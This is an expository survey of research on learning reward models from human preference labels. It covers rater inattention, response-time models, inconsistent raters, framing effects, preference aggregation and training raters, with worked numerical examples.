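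Developers can also avoid settling on one explanation. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping every reward function that fits the data and choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss across them. Suppose A could be anywhere from 2 points better than B to 0.5 points worse. Choosing A risks losing 0.5 points and choosing B risks losing 2, so A is the safer choice. If the range runs from 2 points better to 2 points worse, either choice risks losing 2 points, and the method doesn't favor one over the other. Lazzati and Metelli accept that some data are too uninformative for their method, and recommend collecting more feedback then.

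### Evidence from votes and response times

Xing tested the loop condition on a public dataset of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models. After dropping ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

Even the best-fitting set of scores leaves 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds unexplained, measured by their weighted squares. Random voting error alone would leave 2.5% unexplained on average, and more than 3.5% only one time in 20. The excess is probably real (p = 0.008), but it is small, and the evidence for it is weaker when ties count as half a win for each model (p = 0.06).

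Inattention is only one possible cause of these discrepancies. Each win rate pools many users and prompts, and pooling can produce log-odds that don't add up. Similarity between models can do the same, as with the near-copies that Bakshi and colleagues studied on the same site. Several of the loops with the largest discrepancies involved closely related models, including two versions of GPT-4, although Xing attaches no significance to this.

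A dataset can also pass the test when raters miss something important. If nobody notices security flaws, raters' choices may perfectly fit a Bradley–Terry model whose rewards give security no weight.

Xing's other test used an existing experiment in which every comparison had a correct answer. Twenty-five participants made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The researchers recorded how long each choice took and where the participant looked.

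The same difference in angle affected some participants' choices six times as strongly as others'. Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, equivalent to going from a 50% chance to a 71% chance. This resembles the effect of a default, but the experiment can't show that looking caused the choice, because people may look longer at an option they already favor.

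Average response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target to 1.4 seconds when they differed most. Xing measured information in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, far more than the choice but still very little for a single trial.

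### Does welfare analysis need a model of choice?

Xing's formula is a model of how raters choose their labels. Economists disagree about whether welfare analysis needs such a model. Bernheim and Rangel do not use one, because P* requires only a record of what people chose and under which conditions.

Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant treat choices as the result of a preference and a procedure that distorts it. An analyst using their approach starts with a theory of the procedure and looks for a preference that could have produced all the observed choices. Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti also argue for explicit models of how people choose, because the same choices can have different implications for welfare depending on how the person made them.

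Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin show how we can identify people's mistakes by making an assumption about what they want. Suppose a woman bets as if a run of heads made tails more likely. If we assume she only wants to win money, her bets reveal a false belief about the coin.

Differences that raters do not notice are a strong argument for using a model of how raters choose. Suppose 70% of raters pick a program that exposes passwords because its code is shorter, whichever program they see first. Because the order does not reverse their choices, the majority version of P* ranks the unsafe program higher. Bernheim would exclude these choices if raters had misunderstood the code, but someone must first suspect a misunderstanding and test for it. A developer with a theory of how people read code would know which misunderstandings to test for.

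Relying on a model of attention is risky because other models may fit the choices equally well. A model in which raters overlook security and one in which they don't care about it could both predict every label correctly, yet imply different conclusions about which program is better for users. A model of attention is therefore more useful for deciding what else to measure than for inferring welfare from labels that a developer already has.

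### Separating goals from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that this problem arises more generally in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behavior and contains all the person's biases. An observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation tries to work out both.

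Every reward function fits the behavior if combined with a suitable planner. Suppose a rater always picks a well-written answer with a subtle error over a clumsy but accurate one. She may want accuracy but miss subtle errors, she may want good writing and choose accordingly, or she may want nothing and pick out of habit.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and planner together. By this measure, some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be, because they add almost nothing to a description of the behavior itself. Examples are that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do, or that they want nothing and merely carry out fixed behavior.

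We also can't distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite by choosing the simpler one. A rater who wants accuracy but sometimes misses errors would behave the same as one who wants inaccuracy, acts as if she wanted accuracy, and misses the same errors. Reversing both the reward function and the planner adds little to the length of the program.

These proofs require a programming language that can express such operations briefly, as ordinary languages can. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

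People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they can do this because they share "normative assumptions", which don't come from observing behavior alone. One such assumption might be that people who say they made a mistake are usually right. Most developers would accept that, and it rules out the explanation that the rater secretly wants inaccurate answers, but it doesn't help when a rater never discovers the error.

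*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can learn from the choices of people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different kinds of films. If the observer assumes only that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, the observer can eventually identify a best option but not how much better it is than the others. If the observer assumes that the person chooses by a logistic rule, with steadily improving estimates of each option's value, the observer can also recover the sizes of the differences.

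### Richer models of noise

A developer could model each rater as having a separate level of attention, or let attention depend on features such as the length of the code. The sixfold variation in the bar experiment suggests that this would often fit better than a single level for everyone. But it also assumes that these features account for all the differences in attention, and that the developer can separate their effect on attention from their effect on quality.

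Labels can test only part of this assumption. The developer can check whether the richer model predicts new labels better and whether the log-odds now add up. But in the three-answer example, attention levels of 0.4, 0.2 and 2 with true differences of 1, 2 and 1 fit every win rate exactly, and so do levels of 0.1, 0.08 and 2 with differences of 4, 5 and 1. A richer model is therefore a reasonable way to predict labels, but its estimates of true quality need evidence other than the labels.

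### Response times

People usually choose faster when their preference is stronger, so response times may provide some of this evidence. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that we can't infer anything about a person's underlying preferences from their choices alone unless we make an assumption about the noise.

In an example from the 2018 version of *Time Will Tell*, a person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a one-in-20 chance of winning 20. Their taste for risk varies from moment to moment, and they take the sure payment 60% of the time. But on average they value the gamble slightly more, because they value it much more highly when they feel like gambling.

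Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that response times can reveal the preference if they meet this condition for every time t:

(share of choices for B) · F_B(t) ≤ (share of choices for A) · F_A(t)

F_A(t) is the fraction of choices for A that took no longer than t, and F_B(t) is the same for B. The condition is that, for every time limit t, the person chose A at least as often as B within that limit. If it holds, the person prefers A on average, whatever the shape of the noise. Suppose a person picks A 60 times and B 40 times, but only 20 of the choices for A took under two seconds, compared with 30 of those for B. The condition fails at two seconds, so the preference remains uncertain.

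The theorem assumes that random errors average out to zero and that a larger difference in value at the moment of choice produces a faster choice. These two assumptions replace assumptions about the shape of the noise. Researchers can test the second in an experiment if they know the true differences, as with the bars. Raters who overlook the password flaw violate the first, because their errors all go in the same direction. Their response times could show which program they prefer given what they noticed, but that program may still be the unsafe one.

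Most applications to reward modelling use the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence until it favors one option by a set amount, b. The drift, v, is the average speed at which evidence builds up for the better option. Then:

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv))

average time = (b/v) · tanh(bv)

The choice probability has the Bradley–Terry form, with 2b in the role of attention. Adding response times lets an analyst estimate b and v separately. Whether this exposes hidden differences depends on why raters missed them:

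| Case | True difference | Part that raters can easily see | b | v | Win rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pair, careful rater | 0.1 | All | 1 | 0.1 | 55% | 1.00 |
| Clear difference, hurried rater | 1 | All | 0.1 | 1 | 55% | 0.01 |
| Hidden difference, careful rater | 1 | A tenth | 1 | 0.1 | 55% | 1.00 |

Response times identify hurried raters, who answer a hundred times faster. They don't distinguish near-ties from large differences that raters fail to notice, because evidence builds up equally slowly in both cases. Xing suggests that response times could make this distinction, but the bar experiment didn't test this because it included no large differences that were deliberately hard to see.

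A rater who misses a flaw may also answer quickly, like the Copilot Arena users who seem to have accepted the top completion without comparing it with the other. A method that treats a fast answer as a sign of strong preference would give those votes extra weight.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use response times for a different problem. If six raters slightly prefer A and four strongly prefer B, the majority favors A although the average preference may favor B. They prove that combining choices with response times can recover the average preference, even when each anonymous rater labels only one pair.

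The method was tested on 98 people's choices between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. Its estimates scored about 0.998 for how closely they matched the average of separately estimated individual preferences, where 1 is a perfect match. Estimates from choices alone already scored 0.993–0.994, so the gain was small.

The proof assumes that all raters need the same amount of evidence, b, before they decide. If they don't, the method's estimate of b settles at the level of the least cautious raters. Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating b separately for groups that use different interfaces or do different tasks. The method also treats drift as strength of preference, so a rater who reads code faster may seem to care more about the result. Developers could test for this by timing the same raters on questions with known answers.

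*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) and *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also use drift-diffusion models to learn rewards from fewer choices or to adapt rewards to new people. Standard preference datasets don't record response times, so there is little evidence of how well these methods work with real raters.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids the drift-diffusion model and assumes only that a rater's faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences than the same rater's slower ones. With simulated response times, it matched ordinary training using 61–83% of the data. Real response times didn't help when it was tested on MultiPref, a dataset of language model comparisons by 227 crowd workers. The workers also had to explain their choices and rate several qualities, which may have obscured the time they spent deciding.

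Agreement among four raters was a better signal of strength in the same dataset, and it raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points. But agreement is the same kind of information as the win rate. If all four raters miss the password flaw, they may agree on the wrong program.

### Making differences visible

A developer can also help raters notice what matters, for example by highlighting the lines where two programs differ or having an AI system point out possible flaws. This overlaps with giving raters outside facts, but the aids described here only draw attention to what is already in the answers. Researchers have proposed many such aids in work on scalable oversight, which aims to help people evaluate AI systems whose work is hard to check. Xing argues that these aids are useful only if they increase attention to the comparisons that matter.

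Comparing labels with and without help can also separate explanations that ordinary labels can't. Take the three explanations for a 55% win rate above, and suppose that help raises attention to 1:

- If A is slightly better and raters were already paying full attention, the win rate stays at 55%.
- If A is much better, it rises to 88%.
- If B is much better and raters lean towards A, it falls to 17%.

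The win rate moves towards the better answer as long as the help makes the true difference easier to see and leaves the default unchanged. The developer therefore doesn't need to know how much the help increased attention.

The developer can test the assumption that help makes differences visible by planting known flaws in some answers and counting how many more of them raters find with help. Highlighting harmless differences in other pairs tests the assumption that help leaves the default unchanged. If raters turn against any program with highlighted lines, the highlighting has introduced a new bias. Results with planted flaws may not carry over to real ones, especially if the planted flaws are easier to spot.

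Xing recommends being especially suspicious of near-even splits where safety is at stake, but a developer should also check some clear majorities. If raters lean towards the unsafe program with a default of 1, and give its true disadvantage of 2 an attention weight of only 0.1, they choose it 69% of the time. That looks like a clear preference, but they would choose it only 27% of the time if they gave the disadvantage full attention.

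Helping raters see flaws is the best justified of these corrections for problems like the password flaw, because almost everyone who notices that flaw agrees that it matters. The developer can compare ordinary and assisted labels on samples of code, contracts or medical advice, and use the assisted labels where the win rates change and tests with planted flaws show that the help works. If the win rates don't change, the answers may be equally good, or the help may have failed to reveal a flaw that the raters missed.

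## Discarding inconsistent raters

One participant in PRISM, the public dataset of people's feedback on language models, scored the same exchange three times. The prompt was "Hello", the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the scores were 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. A developer might discard labels from someone like this, or give them less weight. That makes sense if the labels are only noise. But if inconsistent raters also tend to hold different views from everyone else, discarding their labels changes whose preferences the reward represents.

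### How often raters contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. They used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

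Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often people contradict themselves. A wider search of PRISM found almost 44,000 similar pairs, of which 55% were inconsistent. People also had good reason to score some pairs differently, because only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had identical responses. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. In 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, the rater agreed with the researchers and scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher.

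The three remaining pairs are better evidence because both prompts asked for the same thing in different words. The two scores in a pair differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

All of these are scores, which can change without any change in preference. Suppose a rater gives two answers 40 and 60 on Monday, then 70 and 90 on Friday. Both scores have risen by 30 points, but the rater still prefers the second answer. Conversely, if scores of 50 and 52 become 52 and 50, the rater passes the 15-point test even though the preference has reversed. A developer who trains on pairwise comparisons should therefore check consistency by repeating comparisons.

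### Answers without an opinion

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and offering a "don't know" option can change a survey's results a lot.

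To see whether raters do this, Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone had scored the same response from the same model at least 15 points apart. They sorted these into four types:

| Type | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Ask a better question and interpret with caution |
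| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | Use for training |

A constructed preference is one that people work out when asked, as in the gambling experiments. The rater may have found the answer about Kanye West balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. A measurement artifact comes from the task, for example when a rater misunderstands the scale or doesn't read the reply.

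The researchers used judgement to sort the cases, considering the topic, the quality of the response, the pattern of scores, whether different standards might conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, and they present this as support for their categories. The result was almost guaranteed, because they had counted the lack of any plausible preference as a reason to call a case a non-attitude. They also acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

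The 44 cases don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected only contradictory scores. The greeting alone would account for three of the cases, since its three different scores make three pairs.

Some apparent non-attitudes may come from a rater's lack of knowledge. A rater who knows nothing about reactors may not recognize sabotage in a technical description. In that case, explaining the prompt would be better than discarding the rater.

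### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested how much inconsistent raters affect judgements of harm. For this they used a different measure, which doesn't involve repeated or reworded prompts. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each rater on each theme with at least five scores:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of the same number of scores drawn at random from that rater

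A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Filtering out the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, so removing one would shift the overall average by only about 6.6 points. Chance may also explain some of the changed verdicts. In a simulation that drew five raters per prompt, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent raters voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent ones did. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many changes to expect from sampling alone.

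A larger problem is that the ratio can penalize raters for making distinctions. It also favors raters who score most harmful prompts near the top of the scale, because their scores have less room to vary. If someone's average score is m, the variance can't exceed m(100 − m), so the standard deviation can reach 50 points for an average of 50 but only 30 for an average of 90.

Dividing by the rater's overall variance partly corrects for this, but not if the rater puts harmful prompts near the top of the scale and harmless ones near the bottom. Suppose half the prompts are harmless and two raters score each of these 10. On five prompts about violence, the first rater gives 90, 95, 100, 100 and 100, while the second gives 30, 50, 60, 80 and 100, depending on severity. If they score other harmful themes in the same way, their ratios are about 0.01 and 0.7. A filter based on this ratio would discard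 the second rater before the first, although the second may have thought more carefully about each prompt.

Random scoring could also explain the 13-point gap. A rater who scores at random will average about 50, which looks lenient if most people score the prompts higher. Discarding that rater would be reasonable. The ratio can't distinguish random scoring from careful distinctions, but having raters score the same prompts again could.

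Inconsistency by this measure also depended more on the theme than on the rater. In the researchers' statistical model, differences between themes accounted for about half of the variance in the ratios, and differences between raters about a ninth. Age, education, politics and other personal traits predicted almost none of it. Some themes may contain a wider range of prompts, but this is still a reason to examine the themes before blaming the raters.

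### Learning from people who ignore the frame

Economists face a similar problem when framing, such as a default or the wording of a question, affects some people's choices. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* shows how to recover the preferences of people whose choices don't change with the frame, even if each person chooses only once (Goldin and Reck, 2018; final version in the *Journal of Political Economy*, 2020).

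In their example, a company wants permission to use its customers' data. When customers have to opt in, 40% give permission. When the company assumes permission unless they opt out, 65% do not opt out.

The 40% who opt in have gone against the default, so they would presumably give permission under either policy. The 35% who opt out would likewise refuse under either policy. Together they make up 75% of customers, and the other 25% follow the default. The share of consistent customers who prefer to give permission is:

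40 / (40 + 35) = 53%

In general, if a share p₀ choose an option when the frame discourages it and p₁ when the frame encourages it, the share of consistent people who prefer it is p₀ / (p₀ + 1 − p₁). The method requires four assumptions:

- The frame doesn't change what people prefer.
- The people who see each frame are comparable, as when the company assigns policies at random.
- People who would choose the same option under both frames prefer that option.
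- The frame never pushes anyone the other way. For example, nobody gives permission only when it isn't the default.

If the last assumption is false, the method counts some people who defy the default as consistent. They add equally to the number counted as preferring to give permission and the number counted as preferring to refuse it, which moves the estimate towards 50%. The true share of consistent customers who prefer to give permission is therefore at least 53%.

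For raters, the third assumption is the most doubtful. A rater who overlooks insecure password storage under both frames makes consistent but mistaken choices. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their method fails when people make the same mistake under every frame. Ghafouri and colleagues mention a related problem. A rater may consistently take "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer wanted something else.

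The method also doesn't detect non-attitudes. Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A and the other 20% have no preference and pick at random. A wins 90% of the time under both frames, so the method treats everyone as consistent and estimates that 10% prefer B. It identifies raters who follow the frame, but researchers would have to ask each rater the same question more than once to find those who answer at random.

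### When consistent people can speak for the rest

The choices of the 25% who follow the default don't show what they want. If they have no preference, the 53% figure already covers everyone with a preference. If they do have preferences, the share of all customers who would rather give permission could be anywhere from 40% to 65%. Applying the 53% to everyone requires the further assumption that people who follow the default want the same things, on average, as people who don't.

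This assumption seems to have been false for employees at a large American company that changed the default for its pension plan. When employees had to sign up, 49.1% joined, and when the company enrolled them automatically, 85.9% stayed in. By the formula, 63.2% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of those preferred to join.

However, in groups where fewer employees were consistent, fewer of the consistent ones preferred to join. Employees earning over $50,000 were 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning under $20,000. Among consistent employees, the higher earners were also 41 points more likely to prefer joining. After adjusting for pay, age, sex and race, Goldin and Reck estimated that 71% of inconsistent employees preferred to join. The estimate was only 56% under a model in which people follow the default when little is at stake.

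Employees could keep the employer's contributions only after two years, so some had a good reason not to join. Groups whose members often left before then were less likely to prefer the plan. Discarding inconsistent employees would have given too little weight to people for whom the plan was worth less.

Goldin and Reck suggest learning about inconsistent people by changing something, such as time pressure, that affects how easily the frame influences them but not what they want. Suppose the company simplifies its privacy form, and 45% of customers now give permission when they have to opt in and 50% when they have to opt out. The consistent share has risen from 75% to 95%, and 45/95, or 47%, of these customers prefer to give permission. Only a quarter of the 20% who have become consistent prefer to give permission, so the majority among consistent customers has shifted from giving permission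 to refusing it.

A developer could run the same test by giving a random half of raters more time. If the raters who become consistent with more time choose much as those who were consistent without it, it is safer to let consistent raters represent the rest. If they choose differently, discarding the inconsistent raters would have hidden that difference.

### Disagreement between people

Raters can also disagree with each other even when each is consistent. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that one comparison per rater can't distinguish an indifferent population from a deeply divided one. Having each rater repeat the comparison can, because indifferent raters who pick at random will match their earlier choice only half the time.

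A standard reward model pools all raters' labels, which hides this difference. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US government grant for low-income students. If 80% of raters choose those answers, the reward model scores them ln 4 ≈ 1.4 points higher, and the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Poorer students then miss information they need to pay for college, even though no rater was inconsistent or mistaken.

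Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough evenly sampled comparisons and a flexible reward model, the reward ranks outputs by their Borda count, named after an old voting rule. An output's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to each alternative. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Share preferring it to the other two answers | Borda count |
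|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 60% |
| B | 40% over A, 100% over C | 70% |
| C | 40% over A, 0% over B | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer A to B. B may be a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But if the developer had left C out of the data, A would have received a higher reward than B.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible scores for each output instead of a single number. A wide range can mean that people disagree about the output or that raters contradict themselves, so the developer still needs repeated labels to tell which.

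Pooling can also pick an answer that is much worse for people on average than the best one. Halpern and colleagues review research that measures this loss as the worst-case ratio of the best answer's average utility to that of the answer the method picks. Each person's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and η measures how strongly differences in utility affect their choices. When η is large, the worst-case ratio for a standard reward model is at least about η and at most proportional to η². No method that uses one comparison per rater can guarantee a ratio below about η/2.

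The possible loss grows with η because, when η is high, people choose almost the same way whether they care a little or a lot, so it is hard to tell from their choices how strong their preferences are. Part of the loss therefore comes from collecting too little information from each person. These are worst-case losses, and typical losses may be much smaller.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to combine people's preferences explicitly after a developer has estimated each person's separately. The developer could maximize total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group, such as low-income students. The method assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features and that the developer can compare utilities between people. It also needs reasonably accurate estimates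 for each person, so inconsistent labels would cause more trouble than when many people's labels are pooled.

### Removing noise without removing views

In pairwise data, random labels make a preference look weaker but don't reverse it. Suppose attentive raters pick A over B 75% of the time. If a fifth of the pool picks at random, A's win rate falls to 70% and its reward advantage falls from 1.1 to 0.85. More labels would make the estimate more precise. But discarding raters who hold a different view can put the wrong answer ahead, and more labels from the remaining raters wouldn't fix that.

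The same reasoning applies to the majority verdicts in PluriHarms. If the discarded raters had been equally likely to score above or below 50, removing them would have changed verdicts only by chance. The more verdicts a filter changes, the less likely it is to be removing only random answers. The discarded raters may have been careless in a way that favored low scores, or they may really have thought the prompts less harmful.

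Giving inconsistent raters less weight is less drastic than removing them, but it still reduces their influence on the result. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest multiplying each label's contribution to training by a measure of the rater's reliability. Suppose six raters with a weight of 0.5 each prefer A, while four with a weight of 1 each prefer B. B wins 4 to 3, although most raters prefer A. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear whether filtering or weighting produces better reward models.

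One recommendation for measuring reliability is to repeat 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15–20 repeats per rater. Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate. Among raters who repeat their choices 68% of the time, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, about 7% would match on at most 10 of 20 repeats and appear to be choosing at random. The repeats should also include pairs where one answer is clearly better, because even a careful rater may switch choices when the answers are close.

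Discarding a rater is justified when their choices on clear pairs match no more often than chance over many repeats. For greetings and other content that nobody has much reason to care about, it is better to drop the items or offer an "unsure" option, and to keep the rater's labels on other subjects. Before using any filter, the developer should compare the rewards with and without it. If the filter consistently moves them in one direction, such as towards stricter judgements of harm, the developer needs evidence beyond inconsistency that the discarded raters were wrong.

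## Training raters or asking them to reconsider

Instead of discarding inconsistent raters, a developer can try to change how they choose. The developer can train them to compare outputs in the way the reward model assumes, or show them where their choices conflict and let them decide which choices, if any, to change.

### Points so far and best possible play

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested training in a simple driving game in which a van moves around a grid. Each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1, and reaching the goal adds 50. Participants compared pairs of short paths. Most paths were three moves long, and they often ended before the van reached the goal.

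People can compare such paths by partial return, which is the number of points the van collects along the path. They can also compare them by regret, which is the number of points the van loses by not playing as well as possible:

regret = best total from the start − (partial return + best total from the end of the path)

Suppose the van starts six moves from the goal, so the best total is 50 − 6 = 44. On path A, it drives away from the goal, picks up a coin and stops seven moves from it. On path B, it heads straight for the goal and stops three moves away.

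| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| Best total from the end of the path | 50 − 7 = 43 | 50 − 3 = 47 |
| Regret | 44 − 41 = 3 | 44 − 44 = 0 |

A's partial return is 1 point higher, and B's regret is 3 points lower. If choices follow the logistic function, as in the Bradley–Terry model, 73% of people who judge by partial return pick A, and 95% of those who judge by regret pick B.

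Most methods for learning rewards from such paths assume that raters judge by partial return. If raters judge by regret instead, the developer will misread their votes. The paths' partial returns differ only because of the coin, so the developer would take votes for B as evidence that coins are bad.

The distinction disappears when raters compare single, complete answers, as in most language model training, but it matters for AI agents that work in many steps. Suppose a rater sees the first hour of two agents' attempts to repair a program. One has hidden the symptom with a quick patch, and the other has found the cause but fixed nothing yet. A rater who judges by results so far may prefer the first, while one who judges by regret may prefer the second.

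### Three ways to influence the choices

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught every participant the point values, then tried to make their choices fit either the partial return model or the regret model. In the first experiment, participants were shown each path's partial return or regret but weren't told to use it. In the second, they learned to calculate one of the two and practiced choosing by it, with feedback. The third experiment changed only the question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", while the others were asked either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

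The table gives the share of choices that agreed with each model, first in the control group and then in the group that the researchers tried to influence towards that model.

| Intervention | People per group | Agreement with partial return | Agreement with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
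| Training, then labelling a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing raters the quantity had a large effect, but a developer can't normally do this, because the reward model is supposed to learn the points. Training also worked within the same game, but in a new game with a spaceship and different points, only training in partial return had an effect. People trained to judge by regret found it harder to focus and rated themselves worse at the calculation, so they may have been tired. They also had less room to change, because the control group already tended to judge by regret.

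Rewording clearly moved choices only towards partial return. In a further version of the game, tunnels sent the van to random places, so a good decision could turn out badly. The researchers wrote a question meant to make people judge paths by their outcomes, including luck, but it significantly moved choices towards regret instead. This shows how hard it is to predict the effect of a question's wording.

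Apart from the first experiment, these results come from nine or ten people per group. The significance tests treat the choices in each group as independent, although each person made about 50 of them, so one or two unusual participants could have affected the results more than the tests account for. The researchers also excluded people who misunderstood the game. In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained in regret, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

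Rewards learned from the influenced choices usually produced good driving more often than rewards learned from the control group's choices. Training in partial return was an exception. When both paths have three moves, adding 2 points to every move doesn't change which path has the higher partial return. But it turns the penalty for moving into a gain, so the van would score highest by driving around forever. Even raters who follow the assumed model closely can't make up for missing comparisons, and results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial ones in which one path reached the goal early.

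### Whether the reward stayed the same

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people turn their reward function into choices without changing the reward function. They consider the objection that their interventions merely helped people learn the game's scoring. They reply that, if so, one group's choices should have fitted both models best, and no group's did. This reply is reasonable, but the experiment provides little evidence about people's own values, because the game's scoring set what participants were meant to care about.

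After training, some participants may have been calculating scores rather than stating preferences. The researchers asked one group which path had the highest "score so far" and the other which had the highest "biggest possible final score". People can answer these questions correctly by adding up points, without any change in what they value. A developer can still learn the points from their labels, as long as the model used for fitting matches the question people were asked.

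We can't tell from choices between unfinished paths whether the reward changed. Someone who judges by partial return chooses exactly like someone who judges by regret but thinks that nothing after the third move counts. Armstrong and Mindermann proved more generally that the same behavior fits different combinations of goals and ways of choosing.

Finished paths offer a better test of whether training changes what people want. If two paths start in the same place and both end the game, there are no more points to win, so partial return and regret rank them identically. Training people in either model should leave these choices unchanged, apart from errors. If people trained to look at the score so far began to prefer different finished paths, or drove the van differently themselves, the training would probably have changed what they wanted.

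The researchers also asked how often participants agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 6.3 for regret but only 4.2 for partial return. Training in partial return therefore made labels fit the algorithm better by having people follow a rule they often disagreed with. This does little harm when everyone knows the points. But if a developer tells raters that the "correct" label always goes to the agent that has finished more of the work, the raters may learn a new view of good work rather than just a way to report their own. Training is easier to justify when it teaches raters to answer a clearly stated question and leaves the developer responsible for deciding whether it is the right question.

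### Changing the choice or the rule

Training raters starts from a rule the developer has chosen. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, instead asked people which rules they accepted. For each of six axioms of rational choice, their 110 participants, mostly students, decided whether to have the experimenters use it to make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. They then chose between gambles that tend to make people violate the axioms.

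One axiom holds that if you pick a gamble from three, you should still pick it when one of the others is removed. In the researchers' example, someone endorses this axiom and picks a 20% chance of $10 over a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7. But when the 20% chance of $7 is removed, the same person picks the 40% chance of $6. Participants saw the axiom next to their conflicting choices and could drop the axiom, change either choice, or leave everything unchanged.

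Participants endorsed the axioms about 85% of the time, but endorsing an axiom didn't make them more likely to follow it. To measure how readily people accept any rule, the researchers also offered the opposite of each axiom, which participants endorsed only 11% of the time. The table shows what participants did when their choices conflicted with a rule they had endorsed.

| Response to the conflict | Standard axioms (468 conflicts) | Opposite rules (124 conflicts) |
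|---|---|---|
| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Kept the conflict | 37% | 33% |
| Made other changes | 3% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck treat a choice as a mistake if the person changes it to fit the axiom. The difference between the columns supports this interpretation, since people didn't defer equally to every rule.

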